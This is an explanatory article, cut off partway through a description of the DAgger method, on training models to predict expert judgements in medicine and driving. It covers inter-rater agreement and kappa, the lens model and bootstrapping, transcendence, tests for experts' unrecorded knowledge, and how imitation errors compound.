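# Using machine learning to predict expert judgements in health and transport: where learned predictors match experts and where they fail

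## What it means to predict an expert's judgement

Predicting an expert's judgement with machine learning means fitting a statistical model to cases that professionals have already decided, so that it outputs the answer they would probably give in a new case. Developers in medicine and transport often use this method because hospitals and test vehicles already store many professional decisions. Anyone who relies on such a system needs to know what its agreement with experts shows about its safety.

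Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, is a typical medical case. Screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, gathered 128,175 of these photographs and paid 54 American ophthalmologists and final-year trainees to grade them, with three to seven grades per image. They then trained a neural network, a function with about 22 million adjustable numbers, to predict the grades. The numbers start out random. The network computes a severity grade for each photograph, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to bring that grade closer to the doctors' grade. On new photographs, at one setting, the network flagged 90.3% of the images that most of a panel of eight ophthalmologists considered serious enough to refer, and left 98.1%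 of the others unflagged.

The same method can steer a car. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA recorded about 72 hours of ordinary human driving and trained a network to turn the image from a front camera into a steering command (*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, 2016). Training minimised the squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, which means training a system to choose the action an expert took in each recorded situation. On a typical trip in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

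Both systems follow the general approach to predicting human choices that Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths describe in *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions*. An algorithm fits a function from the features of a case to a decision, and researchers test the function on cases that were not used to fit it. A function with low error on those cases predicts the decisions well but does not necessarily explain them. Suppose a doctor always refers a patient who shows at least three signs from a private checklist. Recovering a checklist that fits the recorded referrals is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every instance. If the rule can instead give each sign any weight, a standard method quickly finds one that fits. With enough examples, that rule predicts the referrals to any desired accuracy, even though its weights may not resemble the doctor's checklist.

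### What the model is trained to match

The "right answer" in the training data can come from one expert, from a panel, from an expert's recorded action, or from the world.

A model trained on one expert's judgements reproduces that expert's habits. In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital rated how ill the patient was in the same 60 cases, from A (stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability), using six measurements such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers fitted one model per consultant and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another intensive-care dataset. The models often rated the same patient differently. Sixty cases is a very small training set, so some of this disagreement probably comes from the fitting rather than from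 differences between the consultants.

Panels are meant to smooth out such differences, but the result depends on how the panel reaches its answer. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded eye photographs independently, then discussed every disagreement until they reached consensus. Measured against that consensus, each specialist alone had found between 74% and 82% of the cases of moderate or worse disease. A majority vote of their independent grades found 88.1%, and the other 11.9% were identified only through discussion. A reference standard, the answer against which researchers score a model, can therefore shift by that much even when the experts and photographs stay the same.

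A recorded action is narrower than a verdict because it shows what one driver did, but not whether another manoeuvre would have been as good or better. Some of the steering commands used to train NVIDIA's car did not come from a driver. The team added shifted and rotated images and computed for each a command that would bring the car back on course within two seconds. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared recorded driving with driving that experts approve of. They selected 4,021 short stretches of unusual and difficult driving and had trained raters score alternative paths for the car from 0 to 10, with deductions for danger, illegality, slow reactions and needless braking. Models that stayed close to the recorded path did not reliably earn good ratings. WayNet was among the closest to the recordings but scored well below most of its rivals,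 while HMVLM strayed further than many and ranked near the top. The ratings are themselves expert labels, and nobody drove the alternative paths to find out what would happen.

The outcome is what later happened in the world, such as a death, a biopsy result or a crash. Developers often cannot get outcomes to train on, even though they seem the obvious choice. A patient may lose their sight years after their eye is photographed. Dangerous moments on the road are rare. Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs and found that only about 0.03% contained the kind of difficult situation they wanted, and few such situations end in a collision. A biopsy costs money and carries risk, so doctors do not order one for every patient.

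Some outcomes are unknown because of the decision the model is meant to inform. If doctors withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to such patients as training labels. These guesses may be wrong, and experts disagree about the same patient. Leaving those patients out is also risky, because a model that does well on cases with known outcomes may do badly on the uncertain ones, where doctors most want help.

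Recently, developers have also used AI systems in place of experts. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), several teams have trained clinical models on scores from an AI judge. None of those studies prospectively compared the judge's labels with clinicians' labels using clinical measures independent of the judge.

### Agreement, accuracy and Cohen's kappa

Agreement is how often two judges, human or machine, give the same answer, and accuracy is how often a judge is right. The same recorded answers, and so the same agreement, can be consistent with very different accuracies. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) provides an example. Two clinicians and the language model GPT-4.1 each gave yes-or-no answers on a set of cases, and all three agreed on 66.2% of them. Suppose they were right whenever all three agreed. If GPT-4.1 was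 wrong on all the other cases, it was 66.2% accurate and the clinicians were 87.6% accurate. If it was right on all the others, it was 100% accurate and the clinicians were 78.5% accurate.

The same gap affects published scores. A model with 94% accuracy against expert labels agrees with the experts who supplied them 94% of the time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that this does not mean the model matches clinical reality 94% of the time.

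Agreement among experts is called inter-rater reliability, meaning how consistently different people judge the same cases. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree. Opposite answers to a yes-or-no question show that one rater is wrong, but both may be wrong on the cases where they agree. McHugh's guide for clinical and laboratory researchers is therefore too generous in reading 80% agreement as 80% correct data. McHugh also quotes the statistician Jacob Cohen, who was more careful: "In the typical situation, there is no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments".

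Cohen's own concern was luck. Two raters who guess will sometimes match, and his statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two readers each flag 10 of the same 100 scans and have 5 flagged scans in common, they agree on 90 scans. At those flagging rates, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is about 0.44.

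| | Reader B flags | Reader B passes |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A flags | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A passes | 5 | 85 |

Suppose two readers each flag 10 of 100 scans, with 5 flagged by both. They agree on 90 scans. If each had flagged 10 scans at random, both would flag a given scan with probability 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 and both would pass it with probability 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, so they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. If each reader had flagged 50 scans, with 45 flagged by both, they would still agree on 90, but they would be expected to agree on only 50 by chance, and kappa would be 0.80.

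When a finding is rare, a high rate of agreement can hide much disagreement about the cases that matter. The ophthalmologists who graded one of Gulshan and colleagues' test sets of eye photographs agreed with each other 95.9% of the time on whether to refer the patient. On the images that the majority would refer, average agreement fell to 77.7%, and all eight doctors agreed on only a fifth of them. The network's reference standard was therefore weakest for the patients with disease. The researchers warned that the network might do less well on subtle signs that most ophthalmologists would not identify.

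Kappa has weaknesses too. Its chance term assumes that raters guess independently on every case, but trained doctors don't. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of laboratory samples where agreement was 94.2% but kappa was only 0.555. It is hard to tell from either number whether the laboratory had a problem, so McHugh advises reporting both. McHugh also considers any kappa below 0.60 inadequate for health research, and much expert labelling falls below that threshold. Krause and colleagues report values from 0.40 to 0.65 in earlier studies of retinopathy grading, and the average kappa between pairs of the eleven models in the study by Sylolypavan and colleagues was 0.255.

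It also makes sense to compare a model's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, two groups of graders who judged the same 200 eye scans agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The model scored 0.57 with one group and 0.56 with the other, although only one group had supplied its training labels. It therefore agreed with each group nearly as well as the groups agreed with each other. Finding out whether the model or either group was right about the patients' eyes would require comparing their judgements with outcomes.

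Sylolypavan and colleagues compared their models' ratings with what happened to patients. Half of their 2,600 records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a death. One consultant's model gave an A to 337 of the 1,300 survivors and an E to 229 of the 1,300 who died. A model built from the majority vote of all eleven consultants matched the outcome in about 25% of cases, and one built only from the consultants whose ratings a model could reproduce well matched it in about 44%. These figures are poor, but the consultants had rated how ill a patient was, not predicted an outcome. The researchers equated A with discharge within the hour and E with death.

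### Quick and slow judgements

A steering correction takes an instant, but other professional judgements take hours, and those are harder to collect and predict. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) separates fast judgements, which take about 30 seconds or less, from slow ones, which may need research, calculation or discussion. The paper gives a doctor's advice after a thorough examination as an example of a slow judgement. A single slow label could take five hours of work, according to *Predicting Slow Judgments*, the project page of Ought, a research organisation that took part in the study. The researchers therefore proposed collecting many fast judgements and a few slow ones, and training a model on both to predict the slow ones.

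The idea was tested on volunteers recruited online, who did two tasks. In the estimation task, they judged questions such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, without looking anything up. In the political task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web. Participants gave a probability after 15 seconds on the estimation task and could revise it over a further 60 seconds and then another 180. The corresponding periods for the political task were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. More than 800 people supplied about 26,500 judgements. Each algorithm had to predict a particular person's slow answer to a particular question and was scored by mean squared error, where lower is better.

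| Method | Political statements | Estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Nearest neighbours (people with similar answers) | 0.127 | 0.115 |
| Matrix factorisation (SVD) | 0.124 | 0.102 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.136 |
| Bayesian regression on everyone's answers to the question | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| The true answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
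| People's average answer, given the truth | 0.112 | 0.111 |

The Bayesian regression did best among the methods without access to the correct answers, and it used neither the wording of the question nor the identity of the person. When the researchers withheld 97% of the slow answers from training, its error on the estimation task rose only from 0.098 to 0.114. A predictor that always gave the correct answer was worse at predicting people's answers than one that always predicted 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. A model that is good at predicting what is true can therefore be bad at predicting what an expert will say.

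Evans and colleagues acknowledged several limits to their result. Slow answers were only somewhat more accurate than quick ones, so the success in predicting hidden slow answers is weaker evidence than it looks. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer on each task, too few to tell differences in skill from noise. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the algorithms could learn little from the wording, a limit that reflects the language models of 2018 more than the problem itself. No doctors gave medical advice in the study, but the researchers' observation that a model can do reasonably well on most cases and still make large errors on the demanding ones applies to medicine. Ought wanted models that would recognise an unfamiliar case and then ask a human or take an action known to be safe, an ability that an average rate of agreement does not measure.

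Several kinds of evidence bear on whether a model that agrees with experts is safe. Theory, including the lens model (a psychologist's account of how a judge's use of cues relates to the outcome), can show under what assumptions a model of an expert matches or beats the expert. Comparisons on past cases measure the model's agreement with experts, and its accuracy where the outcome was recorded, but its answers have no effect on those cases. In a simulation, the model's answers affect what happens next, but the results are only as realistic as the simulator. Experiments with doctors and drivers can show how people respond to the predictions. Studies of systems in use can count real deaths and crashes, though it is often hard to know what would have happened without the system.

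## Theory: why a model of an expert can beat the expert

A model fitted to an expert's judgements can be more accurate than the expert, even though its training data contain no outcomes, because people are inconsistent. A tired or distracted doctor may judge the same case differently on two days, and this inconsistency makes the doctor less accurate on average. A model fitted to many of the doctor's judgements captures the consistent part and leaves out most of the fluctuation. Psychologists worked out in the 1960s and 1970s when this gain is large enough to matter.

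### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, describes each case by a set of cues, which are recorded facts such as a blood pressure or a test score. Researchers fit two linear regressions to the same cues. Each is a weighted sum of the cues, with the weights chosen to minimise squared error. The first predicts the reference standard. The second predicts the expert's judgement, and researchers call it the model of the judge when they use it in the expert's place.

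Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, started from an equation that connects the two regressions:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Every term is a correlation, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

- r_a is the validity of the expert: the correlation between the judgements and the reference standard.
- R_e is the predictability of the environment: how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the reference standard.
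- R_s is the predictability of the judge: how closely a weighted sum of the cues follows the judgements.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is high when the expert weights the cues much as the environment does.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the expert picks up something true that the weighted sums miss, such as a combination of cues or a fact that nobody recorded.

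The equation holds for any set of judgements, however the expert makes them. If the judgements and the reference standard are scaled to a variance of 1, r_a equals their covariance. Each can be split into the prediction from its regression on the cues and a remainder. Least squares makes the remainders uncorrelated with the cues, so neither prediction correlates with either remainder. r_a is therefore the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two remainders. The predictions have standard deviations R_e and R_s and correlation G, which gives the first term. The remainders have standard deviations √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and correlation C, which gives the second.

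Now put the model in the judge's place. It follows its own weighted sum exactly, so R_s becomes 1, the second term disappears, and the model's validity is r_m = G·R_e. Subtracting the expert's validity gives Goldberg's comparison:

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The model is more accurate than the expert when G·R_e·(1 − R_s) is larger than the C term. The first quantity is the accuracy the expert loses by departing from a linear rule, and the second is the accuracy gained. Some departures are lapses, and some may follow a deliberate nonlinear rule. The model leaves out both, which makes it less accurate only if the departures were informative.

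### Goldberg's psychologists

Goldberg tested the condition on data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from "least psychotic" to "most psychotic", using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic, and those diagnoses served as the reference standard. The task seemed ill-suited to linear models because clinicians believed the diagnosis depended on the pattern among the scores.

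On average across the 29 psychologists, G was 0.68, R_e 0.46, R_s 0.77 and C 0.08. Consistency therefore added 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.072 to the models' validity, while leaving out everything outside the weighted sum reduced it by 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.046. The typical psychologist had a validity of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31.

That lead is small, but 25 of the 29 models beat the psychologist they came from. Overfitting does not explain their advantage, because the models still won 72% of the time when Goldberg fitted them to a tenth of the profiles and compared them with the psychologists on the rest. The result varied between groups of patients, and in one sample of 181 the typical psychologist was ahead by 0.07.

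A correlation of 0.31 is still poor because it accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the diagnoses. The diagnoses were also expert judgements, made by hospital clinicians. Goldberg's models matched them more closely than the psychologists did, but this does not show whether patients would have fared better under the models or the psychologists.

### Averaging the experts instead

Goldberg also averaged the 29 ratings of each profile and fitted a model to the averages. This time the model did slightly worse than the averages themselves.

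| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| G | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| R_s | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Model's gain from consistency | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Model's loss from the C term | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| Validity of the judgements | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Validity of the model | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging the psychologists' ratings had already removed the noise. When one psychologist accidentally rates a profile too high and another rates it too low, the errors cancel, so the average follows a stable rule far more closely than any one psychologist does. This halves what a model can gain. Removing the noise also raises C, because the useful nonlinear knowledge the psychologists shared stands out more clearly, but a linear model discards that knowledge.

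The average of the 29 psychologists' judgements was also more accurate than the typical model of one psychologist, so a hospital that could afford 29 opinions on every patient would do better to average them than to model one psychologist. Few hospitals can afford that, and Goldberg suggested modelling the average as a cheaper substitute. That model's accuracy is only 0.02 lower than the average's and still higher than the typical psychologist's.

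### How general the advantage is

Psychologists call replacing judges with models of those judges "bootstrapping". In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) combined the equation with results from many studies. He concluded that the model will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, so people can use it "blindly" where they have no outcomes to check it against.

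Rearranging Goldberg's condition shows why the model wins so often. It wins whenever

C < [G·R_e / √(1 − R_e²)] × √[(1 − R_s) / (1 + R_s)]

For Goldberg's typical psychologist, C was 0.08, below the threshold of about 0.13 needed to beat the model. For the average of all 29 psychologists, C was 0.13, above the threshold of 0.09. In most studies, C is much further below the threshold. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, gathered 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers and found average values of 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. With those values of G, R_e and R_s, C would have to exceed roughly 0.35 for the judge to win. Average validity was 0.64 for the models and 0.55 for the people.

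Those averages overstate how well the model can substitute for professionals. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory experiments, often with only two or three cues and designed to keep C at or near zero. C averaged 0.17 among experts and 0.03 among novices. The model still outperformed experts on average, but its lead shrank as people gained experience, and it was smaller when they had to find the cues themselves instead of reading them off a sheet.

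*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviews 35 studies with 52 tasks. It includes only tasks that resemble real decisions and excludes studies that gave the judges feedback. The table shows the average amount by which the model's validity exceeded the judge's.

| Group of tasks | Tasks | Model's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52 | 0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
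| Novice judges | 20 | 0.12 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Expert judges | 32 | 0.03 | −0.07 to 0.10 |
| Medical | 14 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.12 |
| Scored against an objective fact | 33 | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Scored against a test result | 15 | 0.07 | −0.08 to 0.21 |
| Scored against a subjective judgement | 4 | 0.03 | −0.19 to 0.25 |

The researchers count 42 of the 52 tasks as wins for the model, but the differences they list for each task, to two decimal places, amount to 35 wins, six ties and eleven losses.

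Six of those eleven losses were in medicine. Forty general practitioners deciding whether to prescribe an antidepressant matched a guideline expert better than their models did, by 0.05. Three pathologists who graded Hodgkin's disease from real biopsy slides predicted survival marginally better than their models, by 0.01. Clinicians and students who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.14 to 0.19, the largest losses in the review. The remaining loss, of 0.05, came from 29 clinicians rating 181 MMPI profiles, apparently the same sample in which Goldberg's psychologists had come out ahead. Models did better than the experts on other medical tasks, including by 0.07 when nuclear medicine physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease.

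So the evidence for Camerer's "almost any" conditions is weak in medicine, where hospitals would want to rely on it. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected the model's lead for measurement error and similar artefacts, it rose in medicine from about zero to 0.35. That estimate depends so heavily on the correction that it should not carry much weight.

The model's lead was clearest when the researchers scored judgements against an objective fact, such as a company's bankruptcy or a patient's survival. This surprised them, because they expected people to get better feedback on such tasks and so judge better. It also means the model's advantage is more than a better match with other people's opinions. But only four tasks used a subjective standard, too few to establish that the lead differs between the two kinds of task.

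### What the model takes from the expert

The exact weight an expert gives each cue matters little. Armstrong (2001), in *Judgmental Bootstrapping*, describes a reanalysis of four datasets in which equal weights did better than weights fitted to the experts. In a study of sentencing in New Zealand, equal weights did about as well as a model of the judges. This evidence suggests that experts mainly supply the list of relevant cues and whether each should raise or lower the prediction, while the model combines those cues consistently.

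In Armstrong's own review, the models were more accurate than the experts in eight of eleven comparisons, equally accurate in two, and less accurate in one. In that one, interviewers for the Israeli military rated conscripts' chances of success and gave credit for independence. The researchers measured success by disciplinary offences, which independence would not be expected to prevent. The model of the interviewers gave that credit every time, and its validity was 0.216, against 0.230 for the interviewers. Armstrong's explanation is that when an expert uses a wrong rule, the model applies it more consistently than the expert does.

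### From linear models to neural networks

The networks in current medical and driving systems can remove noise in a similar way to a weighted sum of a few cues. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied models that outperform everyone whose behaviour they learned to predict. They say a model achieves transcendence when its average reward, such as its chance of winning a game, is higher than that of the best expert in the training data.

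They first show that a network trained with unlimited data to predict several experts' answers learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities. If it then draws its answers at random from those probabilities, its expected reward is the average of the experts' rewards, which cannot exceed the best expert's.

A network trained on an expert's answers can beat the expert if it always gives its most probable answer. Suppose a doctor is right 70% of the time on every kind of case and makes random errors otherwise. A network fitted to enough of her answers gives the right one a probability of 70%. Drawing at random from its predictions reproduces her 30% error rate, while always choosing the most probable answer removes the errors. If the network learns from several experts, choosing the most probable answer amounts to taking a majority vote. In text-generating models, a setting called temperature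 controls this choice, and a temperature near zero makes the model nearly always give its top answer. A diagnostic classifier that outputs its highest-scoring label also chooses its most probable answer.

A network that outputs a number works more like Goldberg's average. NVIDIA's steering network was trained to minimise squared error, so its output tends towards the mean of the commands that drivers gave in similar scenes. Averaging cancels small random movements of the wheel, but if half the drivers passed an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the mean command could steer the car into it.

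Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess. They trained networks to predict the next move in online games, using only games by players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, where a network almost always plays the move it rates most likely, the 1000 and 1300 networks played at a rating of around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Much of the gain came from a minority of positions. Choosing the most likely move raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions, probably those where a weak player tends to blunder.

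The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found that players' moves in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the other two. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who does so. Stronger players' mistakes are more systematic, and a vote among them cannot recover a move that few of them would consider. If the same holds in medicine, a network trained to copy doctors can improve more on inconsistent ones than on very good ones. The researchers stress that their result concerns the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

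In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two more ways a model can surpass its sources. They tested each with simulated experts who wrote sentences about a network of invented facts.

- **Denoising** is the majority vote just described. It needs experts whose errors are independent. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made different mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly.
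- **Selection** uses different experts for different topics. It works when people speak more often about what they know, so that correct statements outnumber wrong ones on each topic. With enough experts, accuracy came close to 100% even when each knew a tenth of the facts or less.
- **Generalisation** combines facts that no single expert knows together. If one expert knows where a person was born and another knows that town's mayor, the model may be able to name the mayor of the person's birthplace. This was much harder. Accuracy on such questions was 34%, against 20% for a simple guessing rule, and it passed 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step.

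Medicine meets some of these conditions. Specialists mostly label images from their own field, which helps selection, and large grading projects have several doctors grade each image, which helps denoising. But the doctors' errors may not be independent, since people who learned from the same textbooks may make the same mistakes.

### Why shared errors survive

Suppose each expert's estimate is the truth plus an error b that all the experts share plus an individual error with variance σ². If the individual errors are independent, the expected squared error of the average of n experts is

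b² + σ²/n

With b = 2 and σ = 3, the expected squared error is 13 for one expert, 4.9 for the average of ten experts and 4.09 for the average of a hundred. Adding experts brings the error closer to 4 but never below it. The shared error also doesn't affect how closely the experts agree, because it moves all their answers by the same amount. If σ were zero, the experts would agree perfectly and still be wrong by 2 on every case.

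In Goldberg's data, averaging the judgements of 29 psychologists removed most of the random variation, yet the model of the average reached a validity of only 0.33, while the best weighted sum of the same 11 scores reached 0.46. The difference arose because the psychologists weighted the scores wrongly even on average. A formula developed from actual diagnoses reached 0.44 using just five of the scores, which shows why training on outcomes is attractive where developers can get them.

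In an older and more extreme case from 1917, recounted by Armstrong, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears of corn to predict the yield. The experts largely agreed with one another, and a model of a typical judge followed their ratings closely. But the model had only a small correlation with the actual yield, because the judges put too much weight on the length of the ear. In a later study, 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent. Their predictions rose with a patient's suspiciousness (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness had no relationship with actual assaults (−0.03). A model trained on either group would have scored well against a panel of the same experts.

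None of the three routes to transcendence removes such errors. A majority vote returns the majority's mistake, and can make it more frequent. If the doctor in the earlier example gives the wrong answer 70% of the time on one kind of case, a network that always chooses her most probable answer will be wrong on every such case. Selection needs at least one expert who knows the right answer and contributes enough of the labels on that topic to influence the model. Generalisation derives new answers from the experts' beliefs, so false beliefs lead to false conclusions. Abreu and colleagues did not test this, because their simulated experts made no false statements in the generalisation experiments. A model could in principle combine two true facts to reach an answer that contradicts a common mistake, but on cases the experts have labelled, training penalises it for departing from the mistake.

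### When the expert knows more than the model

A model of an expert can also lose to the expert when the expert has information that is missing from the data, which Meehl called "broken leg cues". Armstrong gives the example of a formula that predicts races from a horse's record. It will fail on the day the horse has a broken leg, which may be obvious to anyone at the track. Writing in 2001, Armstrong knew of no researchers who had found this to be a serious problem. Such knowledge raises C in the lens model equation. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average C of 0.13 in tasks where people had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 where the researchers supplied them, which suggests that people who look for cues themselves often notice things the researchers did not record.

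Comparing an expert's accuracy with an algorithm's does not show whether the expert has information the algorithm lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome depends on chance and two quantities, one recorded and one unrecorded. The expert sees both quantities but registers only whether each is high or low. An algorithm that uses the recorded quantity precisely can predict better overall than the expert, but the expert's judgement still contains information about the unrecorded quantity that the algorithm cannot learn from any amount of training on the recorded one.

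Their test looks for that information directly. If an expert used only the recorded facts, then among patients with identical records the expert's decisions should have no relationship with what happens next. The test proceeds in four steps:

1. Pair up patients whose recorded facts are identical, or as similar as possible.
2. Count the errors in the expert's actual decisions about them.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, leaving the outcomes where they are, and count the errors again.
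4. Repeat the third step many times. The share of shuffled datasets that have fewer errors than the real one, with ties broken at random, serves as the p-value.

One way to test whether a doctor uses information missing from patients' records is to pair patients with identical records and swap the doctor's decisions within each pair. Suppose the doctor admits one patient, who turns out to need an urgent procedure, and sends home the other, who recovers. Swapping these decisions turns two correct decisions into two errors. A doctor without extra information would have been equally likely to make the opposite decisions, so over many pairs the swaps should help about as often as they hurt. The test doesn't require a model of how the doctor thinks or depend on which algorithm the doctor is compared with.

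Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for measures such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, and they suggest that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home. The researchers treated an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent intervention to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as incorrect if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time.

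| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | At-risk patients admitted | Other patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were less accurate overall than every rule in the table. But the most accurate rule would have sent home more than a quarter of the patients at risk, so accuracy is a bad guide to safety here. The doctors were cautious and admitted many patients unnecessarily, but they missed almost nobody at risk.

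The test nevertheless found that the doctors were using information missing from the score. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics behind the score. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference to the number of errors, because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. Of the 44 pairs where it did matter, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2 (p < 0.001). No algorithm restricted to those nine characteristics could capture the doctors' extra information. That information may include whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and which the score leaves out.

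The result concerns only nine characteristics, and a model with access to the full medical record might recover much of the missing information. The test shows that this information exists but not how useful it is, since the evidence came from only a few dozen pairs. Using the information would mean combining the doctor's judgement with the score, and the test gives no method for that. A negative result would also be weak evidence that no such information exists, because the same doctors produced a p-value of 0.061 when the test used only 100 pairs.

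Another difficulty is that the doctor's decision can change the outcome. An admitted patient may have a procedure that they would not have had if sent home, and this would link admission to the outcome even if the doctor had guessed. The researchers argue that the problem is limited here because a different specialist usually decides on the procedure and because they could see which discharged patients came back. They acknowledge that the test itself does not account for such effects. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advising, where the adviser's help is meant to change the outcome. If advisers target their help expertly, their actions must be linked to later results among students with identical records, but such a link does not prove that the targeting is expert.

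## Theory: when copying an expert's actions stays safe in new situations

A model's error on one patient's scan has no effect on the next patient's scan, but if a model steers a car slightly too far left, the next camera image shows the road from further left. If the drivers in the training data kept to the middle of the lane, the model has few examples of what to do there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the data. Some medical decisions also form chains, as when a doctor adjusts a drug every few hours and the patient's condition depends on the earlier doses. The lens model treats each case separately, so it cannot show whether copying an expert stays safe over a chain of actions.

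### How errors compound

Behaviour cloning treats driving as a series of separate predictions. It fits a function, called a policy, from situations to actions. Developers measure the policy's error rate, ε, as the share of situations in held-back recordings where the policy chooses a different action from the expert. These recordings contain only situations that the expert got into.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much that error rate guarantees once the policy takes the controls for H steps. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that each step has a loss between 0 (no harm) and 1 (the worst possible). The bound then follows in four steps:

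1. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the expert would have done. It is therefore in a situation the expert would have reached, where the measured error rate applies.
2. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is at most the sum of the chances at each step so far, and so at most εH.
3. After a mistake, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went. Its error rate there is unknown, so assume the worst, a loss of 1 on every remaining step.
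4. The expected extra loss on each step is therefore at most εH, and over all H steps it is at most εH².

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be at most εH, or 0.1. At 1,000 steps the bound reaches 1,000, which is the most the policy could lose, so 99.9% agreement with the driver does not guarantee a loss below the maximum. A car that receives ten steering commands a second reaches 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

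The bound overstates the danger somewhat. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, sketch a version that sums over the possible times of the first mistake. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step and is lost for the rest of the journey after its first mistake, the expected loss in the example is about 4.9. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite problems in which the quadratic growth does occur.

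All these figures measure how much a policy's loss exceeds the expert's, so a policy that copied a reckless driver perfectly would have an excess loss of zero.

### Asking the expert about the model's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting expert labels for the situations that the policy itself gets into. Their method, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
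2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of them.
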